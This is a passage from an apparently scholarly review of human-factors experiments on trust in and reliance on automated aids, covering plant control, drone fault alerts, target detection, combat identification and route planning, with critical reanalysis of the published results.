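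A simpler explanation may be that "To what extent can you count on the pump to do its job?" nearly paraphrases "To what extent do you trust the pump?", so the answers ought to agree at every stage of the relationship. That would explain the replications, but not why Muir and Moray got a different result from the same questions (Lee's were in Japanese). With nine people, the ranking of three overlapping ratings is also fragile. At two of the four points, predictability and dependability were so closely correlated that the regression could not properly separate them.

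The replication did not reproduce even the finding about competence. Overall trust followed "responsibility", meaning whether the pump did the task it was designed to do in the system, more closely than competence. Trust followed competence for three students who ran the pump entirely by hand, and responsibility for three others who never took it out of automatic mode. What people mean by trusting a machine may therefore depend on how they use it, but six students are too few to establish that.

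No fixed order has been replicated, which favours Lee and See's looser account over Muir's. It would therefore be wrong to replace "faith first" with "dependability first" as a rule for designers.

### Trust, self-confidence and manual control

John Lee and Neville Moray used the pasteuriser to study how operators divide the work between themselves and the automation. In their 1992 experiment, trust fell when a fault appeared and partly recovered while the fault continued. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, John Lee's doctoral dissertation, adds that both brief and continuous faults affected trust over several trials. A single rating taken just after a fault would therefore not capture all of the damage to trust.

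Lee and Moray based their account of trust and self-confidence on how operators responded to these faults. The dissertation's second experiment produced the time-series model that explained 60% to 86% of the variation in how much operators used the plant's three automatic controllers. The model included trust, self-confidence and each operator's personal bias. In a third experiment, it still described operators' use of automation under different faults.

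These figures are high for research on behaviour, but they do not measure the effect of trust alone. A model of this type also predicts present behaviour from recent behaviour, and people who are in automatic mode now will often still be in it a minute later. The bias term also matters, because two operators with the same trust and self-confidence could still differ in how much they used a controller if one of them preferred manual control. The rule that people use automation when trust exceeds self-confidence is therefore a fair first approximation, but designers also have to account for habit and individual preference.

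In Jieun Lee's replication, the link between trust and use was much weaker, with a correlation of 0.31 between overall trust and time in automatic mode. The data came from 324 runs by only nine people, six of whom never changed mode, so the correlation mostly reflects differences between individuals. It is weak evidence of whether people switch to manual control when their own trust falls. In interviews, operators said they had chosen automatic mode because they expected better scores from it.

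*Understanding Is Key*, a study of a real automated system, raises a further doubt about this line of work. Laboratory tasks usually let people only turn automation on or off. In some real systems, an operator can leave the automation running and step in to force a particular decision, so distrust need not lead to manual control.

If a leak will wreck a plant in seconds, waiting for the operator's consent may be the most dangerous option. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, considered automation that changes its own level of authority and can make the decision itself when time is short. They thought safety required such automation but were unsure whether people would accept it, so they analysed ratings of how much people trusted it. In a related experiment, Moray, Inagaki and Itoh (2000) varied the reliability of automation that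 managed time-critical faults in a simulated heating plant. People trusted the automation more when it was more reliable, but their self-confidence did not depend on its reliability. Lee and See cite this experiment as evidence that trust falls rapidly once reliability drops below about 90%.

### Constant and changing reliability

Muir and Moray's pasteuriser experiments were also an early test of predictability, because a constant error is easier to anticipate than a variable one. As Lee and See's account predicts, trust grew with experience when the pump was accurate or had a constant error, but not when its error varied.

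In Jieun Lee's experiment, by contrast, trust grew when the pump was accurate or had a variable error, and the constant error reduced operators' scores to 91, compared with 95 for the variable error. But the constant error was 10% of the requested flow, while the variable error was typically about 2%, so the comparison does not separate the effect of a fault's predictability from that of its size. Lee's Bayesian analysis, which weighs two explanations against each other, strongly favoured no difference between the pumps in how trust grew.

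An automated aid whose reliability stays constant can make people complacent. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people track a target and manage fuel by hand in a simulated cockpit while an automated aid watched the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. For some participants, the aid's reliability stayed at either 87.5% or 56.25%. For others, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. Participants with the alternating aid noticed 82% of the malfunctions that the aid missed, compared with 33% for those with the constant aid. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, where watching the gauges was the only task, participants with either kind of aid noticed nearly all the malfunctions.

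Complacency seems to come from dividing attention among several tasks and giving the least to the one that appears to need no help. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because someone who rarely checks a good aid will miss some of its failures but may do better overall by using the time for other work. Researchers can call this complacency, in the sense of checking too little, only if they know how much checking would have been best, which they can't learn from a count of missed failures.

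Steady reliability also does not make an aid's individual failures predictable. In a 2004 follow-up, Bagheri and Jamieson told participants how the aid's reliability depended on the circumstances. The participants caught more of its failures and did no worse at their other tasks. This is better evidence for the value of predictability than the contrast between steady and changing aids, because these participants had some idea of when to look for failures.

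Most real aids improve with updates or deteriorate as conditions change, rather than on a fixed schedule, and users have to notice the changes for themselves. Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, varied when a collision-avoidance aid made errors in a simulated farm vehicle. People rated both the aid's reliability and their trust in it lower when the errors were more recent, so their ratings did not simply reflect its average performance over time.

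Experiments at Dalhousie University in Canada, published in 2024, gave people a longer series of changes. With advice from an aid, participants judged 300 times whether a pattern contained more blue or more orange squares, when the numbers were nearly equal. For one group the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% in six steps, and for another it fell from 100% to 50%. Trust declined in both groups, even the one whose aid improved. A third group started with an aid that was 70% reliable, and its trust rose as the aid improved. A poor start seemed to have done lasting harm to trust, although participants were not told whether their answers were right and so had little way of discovering that the aid had improved.

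Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, repeated the experiment with 80 online participants, who now answered before seeing the advice. This let the researchers measure dependence as the share of disagreements in which people switched to the aid's answer. Trust stayed flat in both groups. Dependence rose slightly as the aid improved and fell slightly as it worsened. The two trends differed from each other, but neither clearly differed from zero.

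Accuracy followed the aid's reliability closely, which Holland and colleagues take as further evidence of dependence, but it isn't evidence that dependence changed. Someone who is right 70% of the time alone, and who switches to the aid's answer in half of all disagreements, would score 85% with a perfect aid. With a 50% reliable aid, the same person would score 60% if their errors and the aid's were independent. Joint performance would fall by 25 percentage points with no change in the person's behaviour.

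Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, told another 80 people the right answer after every trial, but trust still did not follow reliability. People who began with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout than those who began with the poor one, but neither group's trust changed detectably as reliability moved by 50 points. The group that began with the poor aid seems to have relied on it less, since their accuracy followed its reliability less closely. Together, the three experiments suggest that first impressions can last, although in the second one the starting level of reliability made no difference to trust. In all three, participants risked losing no more than a small bonus.

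People may simply fail to notice changes. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected phone screens for scratches with an aid that was initially 75% or 90% reliable. After training with the aid, they did 100 more trials, during which its reliability stayed the same or was 5 or 10 points lower. They had to press a button if they thought it had got worse. The fitted equations give these chances that a typical participant had pressed the button by the end:

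| Actual fall in reliability | Aid began at 75% | Aid began at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

Tan and colleagues emphasise that a good initial record makes people slower to report a small decline. After 100 trials, half of the reports had come in once the better aid had fallen by 4.6 points, compared with 2.5 points for the worse one. But users of the worse aid also raised far more false alarms, pressing the button nearly a third of the time when nothing had changed. In signal detection terms, users of the better aid had a higher threshold for reporting but were also more sensitive to real change. Their greater sensitivity makes sense, because five extra errors in 100 are easier to notice when the usual number is ten than when it is 25.

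These participants knew that the aid might deteriorate and had a button to report it. An operator with other work and no such warning would presumably take longer to notice. The experiment tested how people detect a change, and it does not show whether those who noticed one would also have trusted the aid less or stopped using it.

### Misses and false alarms in drone monitoring

The type of error an aid makes may matter as much as how often it errs. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had 39 student pilots fly a simulated drone, search the ground for targets and watch the drone's system gauges. Ten system faults occurred over the flights. One group had no aid, and another had an auditory alert that was always right. Two other groups had alerts described as 60% reliable. One gave three false alarms and missed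 one fault, and the other gave one false alarm and missed three faults. The researchers told pilots which way their alert tended to err, and tracked where they looked.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time to faults, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Ground targets found, low workload | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
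| Time looking at gauges, low workload | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |

Every group detected all the faults when workload was low, but when it was high, pilots with either imperfect aid detected fewer than those with no aid. Wickens and Dixon had estimated elsewhere that an aid is worse than none if its reliability is below about 70%, and these aids were 60% reliable. False alarms also reduced compliance. When workload was high, pilots took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert from the aid that mostly gave false alarms, compared with about four seconds with either of the other aids. They then spent about another seven seconds making sure the fault was real.

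Misses reduced reliance. Pilots who expected misses watched the gauges more than pilots who had no aid, and they seem to have found fewer ground targets as a result, though that difference could be chance. This fits Joachim Meyer's theory that false alarms affect compliance and misses affect reliance. The theory fits less well with the finding that pilots whose aid mostly gave false alarms also kept watching the gauges while it was silent, about as much as pilots with no aid, although it seldom missed a fault.

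With ten faults per pilot, a few events could change these percentages considerably. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) therefore used more trials and a simpler task. Thirty-two students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Half of the 80 trials contained a fault. One aid made 32 false alarms and no misses, and another made 32 misses and no false alarms, so both were right 60% of the time. The first aid was always correct when it was silent, but only 56% of its alerts were correct. For the second aid, these figures were reversed.

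Students took 1.7 seconds to respond to a true alert from the aid that gave false alarms, but only 0.4 seconds with the aid that missed faults, as fast as with a perfect aid. So misses did not reduce compliance. False alarms reduced both kinds of dependence. Students whose aid gave false alarms steered worse than those with a perfect aid even before any alert had sounded, apparently because they were checking the gauge unnecessarily. They were also worse at telling real faults from harmless readings than students whose aid missed faults.

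Dixon and colleagues offer three explanations. Frequent alerts may interrupt the steering. False alarms are annoying and easier to notice than misses, so they may lower people's opinion of the aid as a whole. Or people may look at the gauge in advance so they can judge the next alert quickly. The experiment's design makes the last explanation more likely than it would be in real life. The aid with false alarms gave an alert in 72 of the 80 trials, always 5 to 12 seconds after the start, so a student who looked early was preparing for something that nearly always happened. A drone crew that gets a few alerts a day would have much less reason to look early.

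Participants in the drone monitoring experiment and its simplified successor were not asked how much they trusted the aid, so it remains a guess that false alarms affected their behaviour by spreading general distrust. The finding about performance is more secure. For the same overall reliability, frequent false alarms harmed fault detection more than frequent misses did, at least when people could check the gauges and had been told what to expect. This does not settle where a designer should set the alarm threshold, because operators who cannot see the raw data will not catch the aid's misses.

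### Army aviators and a 20-point difference

Nearly all the people in these experiments were students or online volunteers. But in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, a US Army report, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 Army aviators with an average of nearly 2,200 flight hours. They used a cockpit simulation derived from the kind Parasuraman and colleagues had used. Each aviator simultaneously monitored systems, handled communications, tracked a target and managed resources, and could hand any of the four tasks to automation. The system prompted them to do so when their performance slipped.

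The aviators completed four trials of about five minutes each, two with automation that was 70% reliable and two with automation that was 90% reliable. Ranes and colleagues distinguish three forms of dependence: "delegation" is turning the automation on unprompted, "compliance" is turning it on after a prompt, and "reliance" is the share of time it was on. The aviators filled in a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation before the first trial, and the trust checklist by Jian and colleagues after each trial.

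The difference in reliability had no detectable effect on how much the aviators used the automation. Those with a greater general tendency to trust automation also gave higher trust ratings after the trials, but neither this tendency nor the ratings predicted whether aviators delegated a task, complied with a prompt or left the automation on. The type of task and the workload did predict use. Out of 68 trials for each task, aviators delegated resource management in 59, tracking in 51, communications in 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when they reported a heavier workload.

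Task scores were about one point higher for each additional 10% of the time that the automation was on. The work did not feel any easier to the aviators, perhaps because they kept checking what the automation did.

This result is the clearest separation of stated trust from use in any of the fault management experiments, and it comes from aviators, whose behaviour matters most to a military designer. However, it is a null result from only 17 people. In a simple comparison with that sample size, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and use. Repeated trials help somewhat, but they do not make up for the small number of aviators.

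The short trials are a bigger problem for the result on reliability. The researchers produced the two levels by adjusting how quickly and closely the automation performed, so the aviators had no series of plainly right and wrong answers to count. Tan and colleagues' equations suggest that, after 20 trials, reliability must fall by roughly 16 to 18 points before half of users report a drop, and those users had been told to look for one. A busy aviator with five minutes may well have missed a gap of 20 points. Ranes and colleagues suggest that aviators considered both levels good enough. They don't report whether trust ratings differed between the two, which would have helped to show whether the aviators ignored the difference or never noticed it.

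The contrast with Muir and Moray, who found that operators used the automation they trusted, may also come from differences between the tasks. A pasteuriser operator trained for hours and then had one main choice to make about one pump. The aviators had four jobs competing for their attention, and imperfect automation could still do one of them while they did the other three, so an aviator can turn it on despite doubting it.

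## Experiments on target detection and combat identification

Unlike the Army aviators, a soldier searching for a target answers a single question, on which an aid can only give a second opinion. To study how people respond to such an opinion, researchers at Cameron University in Oklahoma showed students slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby Army post, and asked them to decide which slides contained a camouflaged soldier.

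*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army, describes a task in which each student saw about 200 slides for three-quarters of a second each. About half the slides contained a soldier, sometimes in plain view and sometimes hard to find. The researchers told students that their aid, a "contrast detector", scanned each photograph for contrasts that suggested a human being. The aid then showed the word "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one. Students gave their own answer without a time limit and rated their confidence in it. The instructions described misses and false alarms as equally serious.

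### Trust after the first errors

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three experiments using the task. Students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. Students who received an explanation trusted and depended on the aid more, even when it did not deserve their trust.

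This fits Lee and See's view that an error does less damage when the user understands it. But explanations also raised unwarranted trust, so the result is a poor argument for using them to calibrate trust. Bagheri and Jamieson's participants knew when to expect failures, but knowing why an aid made past errors may not help anyone spot the next one. For example, a student might learn that shaded undergrowth can produce the same contrast as a uniform. That would excuse the aid's past errors, but after such a brief glimpse the student might not know whether a soldier or a bush triggered the latest "present".

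Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) offered a reason why errors reduce trust so much in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task*. In three experiments with nearly 275 students, they compared advice from a machine with advice from a person. The students favoured the machine in their own reports, but their behaviour showed more disuse of it than of the person. To explain the mismatch, the researchers assumed that people have a "perfect automation" schema. On this view, people expect a machine to be nearly flawless, so they notice and remember its errors and end up underrating it.

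An earlier experiment by the same group measured these high expectations directly by asking students to predict how many errors their aid would make on the next 200 slides. Students expected about 14 from an automated aid and 46 from a previous participant. They therefore expected the machine to be 93% accurate, so "perfect" is an exaggeration. An aid with 90% reliability would make only about six more errors than they expected. Such a small shortfall can hardly explain why students came to distrust reliable aids, unless each error counts for much more in memory than each success. In the 2002 experiments, this greater weight on errors was inferred from the mismatch between reports and behaviour, which could have other causes.

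### Ignoring a good aid, following a bad one

If errors make people distrust good aids, disuse should be the main problem. In a 1999 experiment by Moes and colleagues, students learned after 200 trials that their aid had made half as many errors as they had, but 67% chose to ignore its decisions. In a similar experiment by Dzindolet's group, 81% of students chose their own answers over those of an aid that had done far better.

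But another experiment, with 91 students, seemed to find the opposite. The aids were right 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. Dzindolet and colleagues counted a student's error as misuse if the aid was wrong and as disuse if the aid was right. The probability of error was 0.27 after wrong advice and 0.13 after right advice, and students were more prone to misuse whatever the aid's reliability. The researchers concluded that misuse was more common than disuse.

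The two probabilities do not support that conclusion. They would be equal if a student ignored the aid and the student's errors were independent of the aid's. Relying on the aid at all, even sensibly, makes the first probability larger. A student who followed a 90% reliable aid on every slide would score 1.00 for misuse and 0 for disuse, even though this might well be the best policy.

How often each kind of advice occurs also matters. The table applies the two probabilities to 200 slides. It is only a rough guide, because the probabilities are averages across the groups and the researchers estimated them from confidence ratings as well as answers.

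| Aid's reliability | Student errors after wrong advice | Student errors after right advice | Total | Errors if the student always followed the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.4 | 23.4 | 28.8 | 20 |
| 75% | 13.5 | 19.5 | 33.0 | 50 |
| 60% | 21.6 | 15.6 | 37.2 | 80 |

With the best aid, students made about four-fifths of their errors after correct advice and would have done better by always following it. By this measure, they depended on it too little. Most errors came after wrong advice only with the worst aid. People seem to make poor use of highly reliable aids in other detection tasks too. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people aids that were 93% reliable and compared their results with seven statistical models of combining two judgments. People used the aids inefficiently, scoring below the ideal combination.

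### Advice before or after the person's own answer

Dzindolet and colleagues instead attributed the contrast between the experiments to when students saw the aid's advice. The 91 students saw it before they answered, so they could use it as a shortcut and skip some of the work of judging the slide. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka had named this tendency automation bias. In the experiments that found disuse, students answered before seeing the aid's decision, so they could not use it as a shortcut.

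The explanation is plausible, but the experiments also asked people to make different decisions. The students who answered first chose once, at the end, whether to have their reward based on their own answers or the aid's. In the version with the 81% result, they earned 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials. Someone who was right 80% of the time could expect $4.00 from their own answers and $4.50 from an aid that made half as many errors. Many people would give up 50 cents to have their own work count.

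In one experiment, 23% of participants wrote that they trusted the aid less than themselves. Others gave moral reasons, saying it was fairer for the reward to depend on their own performance. Of the students with a human adviser, 44% gave such reasons, compared with 17% of those with a machine. Among students who had learned that they and the automated aid were about equally accurate, 71% said that choosing the aid would earn them no more. They were right, so choosing themselves was not harmful disuse. The choice therefore measures a preference for self-reliance as much as distrust. Beliefs about accuracy still played some part, since frequent feedback on the aid's better record reduced disuse in a later experiment.

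Dzindolet and colleagues call their evidence on timing "indirect". A direct test would use one measure of dependence throughout and randomly assign who sees the advice first. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, by Merritt, Sinha and colleagues, participants screened X-ray images, gave a first impression, and then received advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. They made little use of either adviser, as the timing explanation predicts, but this was not a direct test because no group saw the advice first. Disuse also has a simpler explanation when the advisers disagree about a yes-or-no question. One of them must agree with the participant, whose first impression then has a two-to-one majority.

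A designer can have the sight box a vehicle from the gunner's first glance, so the advice comes before the gunner's judgment, or have the system wait for the gunner's decision and then signal any disagreement. The Fort Sill experiments are a reason to test both versions, but they cannot show which would lead to fewer wrong decisions.

### Stated confidence and expertise

An aid could also help its user by showing how likely each piece of advice is to be right. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009), Spain and Bliss tested this with 41 students who searched simulated radar images for a hidden enemy target. Each image appeared for one second. A message then gave the aid's confidence (75%, 50% or 25%) that a target was present. These figures were accurate; for example, three-quarters of the images rated 75% contained a target. On other trials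 the aid gave no advice. Half of the images were clear and half were distorted.

The researchers told one group that the aid was an advanced system with superior test scores, and the other that it was obsolete and had done badly in tests. Both groups received the same advice. The table shows how often students reported a target.

| Aid's stated confidence | Clear images, both groups | Distorted images, "expert" aid | Distorted images, "novice" aid |
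|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 77% | 85% | 74% |
| 50% | 52% | 66% | 53% |
| 25% | 34% | 37% | 42% |

Students used the stated confidence whichever description they had read. The description mattered only when the images were distorted and the stated confidence was 50% or more. False alarms also rose with stated confidence, which Spain and Bliss see as a drawback. At a stated confidence of 75%, students reported a target in 81% of the distorted images that had none, compared with 57% when they had no advice. The researchers compare this to automation bias.

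The published averages allow a more favorable interpretation of the extra false alarms in the group with the "expert" aid. With distorted images and 75% confidence, students reported a target about as often when there was none as when there was one, so they apparently could see almost nothing and were guessing. Since three-quarters of these images contained a target, always guessing "target" would have been right most often. The group with the "expert" aid came closer to doing this and was right about 66% of the time, compared with 62% for the other group. Their extra false alarms would be a net loss only if a false alarm did considerably more harm than a miss. At 50% confidence, however, the extra reports of targets did not improve accuracy.

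*The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust* (Spain, 2009), a dissertation supervised by Bliss, used a similar task with 115 participants, who also rated their trust in the aid's advice. The aid's stated confidence and expertise affected trust and compliance, especially when image quality was poor. Spain concluded that people had judged the aid by analogy, from surface features such as its reputation, rather than working out what each confidence figure implied, and that their trust was inappropriate when the aid's confidence was low. The behaviour of the 41 students fits this conclusion, since at 25% confidence they reported too many targets under either description, although the aid's figure implied that three in four images were empty.

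### Telling soldiers how reliable a friend-or-foe identifier is

Combat identification means telling friends, enemies and bystanders apart before firing. In one type of system, a device on a soldier's rifle sends out a signal, and transponders on friendly soldiers' helmets answer it. An answer identifies the target as a friend. Without one, the device reports "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder is broken.

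The more often friendly soldiers' transponders fail, the less likely it is that a target shown as "unknown" is an enemy. Suppose a soldier checks 50 friends and 50 enemies. If 40 of the friends' transponders respond, 10 friends and 50 enemies show as "unknown", so 83% of the unknowns are enemies. If only 25 respond, the figure falls to 67%, and the soldier should be slower to fire on an unknown even though the display looks the same.

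In 2009, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested whether people make this adjustment. Twenty-four participants did a simulated identification task with and without an aid. The aid's reliability varied, and half of the participants were told what it was. The researchers measured reliance through response bias, a signal detection term for how readily a person gives one answer rather than the other. Participants who knew the reliability adjusted their bias more appropriately than those who had to estimate it. Trust in the aid's feedback was related both to beliefs about its reliability and to reliance on it, but beliefs and reliance were not directly related. This pattern resembles Lee and See's chain from belief to attitude to behaviour, although 24 people are too few to establish causation.

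Yet the 91 students with the contrast detector also knew how reliable their aid was, and it made no difference to their balance of errors. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that the students heard the figure too early and might have needed reminders. The design could also matter, since each of those students had one aid, whereas participants in the identification experiment used the same aid at different levels of reliability. A figure of 75% may mean little without another to compare it with. Telling users how reliable an aid is also requires someone to know the true figure, and a transponder's failure rate on a test range may not hold in dust, rain or a crowded street.

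### Tanks, houses and the 70% rule

Wickens and Dixon pooled a wide variety of studies to get their rule that an aid must be 70% reliable to be better than none. *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task* (Monfort, 2017) tested this rule with battlefield vehicles as targets. The reliability an aid needed depended on whether it made misses or false alarms, how far away the vehicles were, whether the person had to find a vehicle or name its type, and which outcome was measured. Error type, distance and task strongly affected performance but had less effect on trust or perceived workload.

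Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) describe the search task more fully in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*. They asked 140 students and online workers to click on every tank in a series of grassland scenes. An augmented reality system, which lays computer graphics over a view of the world, placed an icon above objects it classified as tanks. For one group the system left some tanks unmarked, while for the other it marked every tank but also some houses. Reliability varied from 25% to 100% in six steps, and participants rated their trust after each.

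The aid's misses did no harm even at 25% reliability. People searched longer and found the unmarked tanks themselves. Even a few false alarms, however, made people miss more tanks than they had with no aid. People whose aid gave false alarms were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as those whose aid missed tanks, and twice as likely to click on something else. They also spent less time on each scene as false alarms increased, which Monfort and colleagues interpret as giving up. Distance made both problems worse. But the two groups trusted the aid about equally, and neither ever trusted it more than themselves.

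Some caution is necessary, because the two aids were not equivalent at the same reliability. Monfort and colleagues defined reliability as the share of 36 objects that the aid treated correctly. At the 25% level, these were:

| Type of error | Tanks present | Tanks marked | Houses marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 36 | 9 | 0 |
| False alarms | 9 | 9 | 27 |

The second group had a less reliable aid and also a quarter as many tanks to find, so some of the increase in missed tanks may have come from their being rare. But every tank had an icon above it, so a person who inspected only the icons would have found them all. People still missed some, which is good evidence that false alarms made them search less carefully.

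It's less certain that false alarms are worse than misses in general. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* also found this with drone alerts, but *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a Flinders University thesis, did not. Its participants screened simulated baggage with an aid that was 95% reliable, and false alarms harmed their performance no more than misses did. An aid that is wrong one time in 20 may make too few false alarms to wear anybody down.

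In a more recent experiment, 50 students searched sonar images of the seabed for mines. All of them had an automated aid that was wrong in about 31% of trials. For half of the students, most of its errors were false alarms, and for the others most were misses. The computer also gave them advice that supposedly came from a human "co-commander" in the next room. Trust in the aid declined during the session by about the same amount in both groups. Surprisingly, students whose aid mostly missed mines trusted the co-commander more, and only they became more confident in themselves. The researchers suggest that these students credited themselves and the co-commander with finding mines that the aid had overlooked. If people do compare their trust in an aid with their self-confidence, the kind of error it makes could change how much they use it without changing how much they trust it.

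### Obvious and subtle errors

A soldier can notice an aid's error only if he knows the right answer himself, so errors on easy cases have a special influence on his trust. Suppose a student is certain about 100 of 200 slides, and the aid gives the wrong answer on 20. If all 20 errors fall on the easy slides, the student sees an aid that is right 80% of the time, although it is perfect on the difficult ones. If they all fall on the difficult slides, the aid appears perfect but is right only 80% of the time where the student needs help. Both aids are 90% reliable overall, but the student is likely to trust the second more, even though it is less accurate on the slides where he needs help.

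In two target-detection experiments published in 2006, people trusted an automated aid less when it had failed on easy trials than when it had failed on difficult ones. They also disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where its advice would have been useful, and their overall performance suffered. In the first experiment the aid's errors were all misses, while the second also varied whether they were misses or false alarms. Both types of error had similar effects, so the difference came from how obvious the errors were.

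Failure on an easy task is a better sign of failure on harder ones in people than in software. A recruit who can't recognise a tank in an open field is unlikely to recognise one under netting, but what is hard for a person need not be hard for a program. A contrast detector could overlook a man in flat light whom anyone can see, and still pick out a hidden one by a patch of cloth that is slightly too dark. The same reasoning suggests a fault in the "perfect automation" account. People might abandon an aid after a blatant error because of what the error seems to imply about harder cases, whatever they had expected beforehand.

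In the tank-search experiment, by contrast, placing an icon above a nearby house was an obvious error, but participants trusted the aid that did this no less than the one that missed tanks. This is weak evidence that obviousness doesn't affect trust, because a large unmarked tank is just as easy to notice. Monfort and colleagues also had participants practise with a very unreliable aid, so that everyone's first loss of trust would come before the measurements began.

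### From students to soldiers

Few of these experiments tested soldiers, but Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, recruited 22 US Army drone operators with an average of six years' experience. Each flew a one-hour mission in the Army's simulator, searching a busy civilian area for a high-value target. A new target identifier also gave alerts for enemy armoured personnel carriers, and the operator had to confirm or reject each alert. Half of the operators received 10% false alerts, and the rest received 30%.

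Operators of the two versions gave similar ratings on the two main trust questionnaires, by Jian and colleagues and by Madsen and Gregor. On individual questions, operators of the better version were more likely to agree that it analysed problems consistently and that they would believe it over themselves when uncertain. They seem to have noticed the difference, even if it did not change their overall trust. But these few questions were picked from long questionnaires, where some differences will appear by chance. The pandemic also kept the sample below the planned 34. Wilson and colleagues recorded how often operators clicked on the suggested targets but published no comparison, so the experiment provides no evidence about dependence.

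The researchers found a possible role for fatigue. Most operators arrived after a duty day of more than 12 hours. Among the most tired, trust was about five points higher for the better version of the aid than for the worse one, while among the least tired the difference was less than half a point. The researchers suggest that tired people become more sensitive to an aid's failures because checking its work is one more task. The 22 participants were divided between two versions and three levels of fatigue, which left fewer than four in each group on average, so the result needs repeating. If the result holds, experiments on rested students will be poor predictors of how much a tired crew trusts an unreliable aid.

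We can still learn some things about soldiers from experiments on students viewing slides. A soldier's eyes are no better than a student's at checking a shape that appears for three-quarters of a second, and the probabilities of right and wrong advice are calculated the same way for both. The results transfer worst where the researchers fixed conditions for convenience. Half of the Fort Sill slides contained a target, whereas nearly every view on a real patrol is empty, so the positive predictive value of an alert would be much lower on patrol. The students also had to treat misses and false alarms as equally serious, but in combat the relative seriousness of overlooking an enemy and shooting a friend changes with the situation.

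It is also unclear whether danger would make people rely on automation more or less. Dzindolet and colleagues argue that when the outcome matters a great deal, people work harder at the task themselves and depend less on automation. They therefore expect disuse to be the main problem in combat and suggest that misuse "may not exist at all" there, citing interviews in which Gulf War soldiers said they had switched off their automated systems. Yet they also predict that higher rewards or penalties would have reduced disuse among their students. Monfort and colleagues add that even highly motivated soldiers cannot stay attentive through long periods without contact, and that checking false alarms would tire them sooner. A soldier might therefore check every box in the first hour of a watch and none in the sixth, a change that a half-hour experiment could not detect.

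## Experiments on route planning and navigation

In the tank-search experiments, a person who clicked on a house could see that its icon was wrong. Drivers who follow a route planner get much weaker evidence of whether its advice was good. A driver whose trip takes 40 minutes doesn't know whether the other road would have taken 30 minutes or an hour. A planner that picks the best route nine times in ten may therefore seem much the same to the driver as one that picks it six times in ten.

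*Driving with Guidance* (2023) cites a comparison of four navigation apps whose users thought the routes were similar in quality. It adds that people tend to keep the app they know, and that past experience strongly affects their trust in it. *The attribution of success when using navigation aids* cites evidence that people find it hard to learn what highly automated systems can and cannot do. Comparing routes fairly takes effort even for researchers. In one field trial, pairs of drivers left the same place for the same destination at the same time, and had to follow the guidance system's directions.

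Drivers probably notice a route planner's misses more easily than its false alarms. A driver whose planner misses a traffic jam ends up sitting in it, but a driver who avoids a road because of a false warning never sees that the road was clear. Dixon and colleagues suggested the opposite for alarm systems, that people notice false alarms more easily than misses.

Some experimenters deal with this by telling participants how their routes turned out. Others withhold the outcome and study what people go by instead.

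### Trust, self-confidence and the choice of mode

An experimenter who tells participants the outcome of each route can control the error rates of both the automatic planner and the participant. De Vries, Midden and Bouwhuis (2003), in *The effects of errors on system trust*, gave participants 26 route-planning trials. Participants planned ten routes by hand and left ten to the automatic mode, then chose a mode for each of the last six. The researchers varied the error rate in both modes, so a participant could get good results from the planner and poor results by hand, or the reverse.

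The difference between trust in the planner and self-confidence predicted how often participants chose the automatic mode. This supports the rule from plant control in a task with quite different demands. Participants were also biased towards their own ability, so people may often not use a planner that performs only as well as they do.

The 20 compulsory trials probably made the rule work better than it would on the road, because they gave everyone a record of both options, which drivers seldom have.

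### Consistent routes and other people's opinions

On most real journeys, drivers don't find out how good their route was, and participants in the next experiments didn't either. In *Modeling the antecedents of system trust*, a 2003 workshop paper, De Vries and Midden asked Dutch students to act as dispatchers for cars in London, a city whose traffic they didn't know well enough to judge a route. Each student used four planners that looked identical but supposedly worked out their routes in different ways. Two always favoured main roads, and the other two picked at random from a set of alternatives. Before using each planner, the student read that either a majority or a minority endorsed it. To give them a reason to care about the routes, students could also stake credits on each one being faster than those in a database of real trips.

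At first, students trusted a route planner more if a majority had endorsed it. Once they had used one that always favoured main roads, the endorsement no longer affected their trust. After they used the random planners, trust fell whether or not a majority had endorsed them, but the endorsement still affected how much students trusted them.

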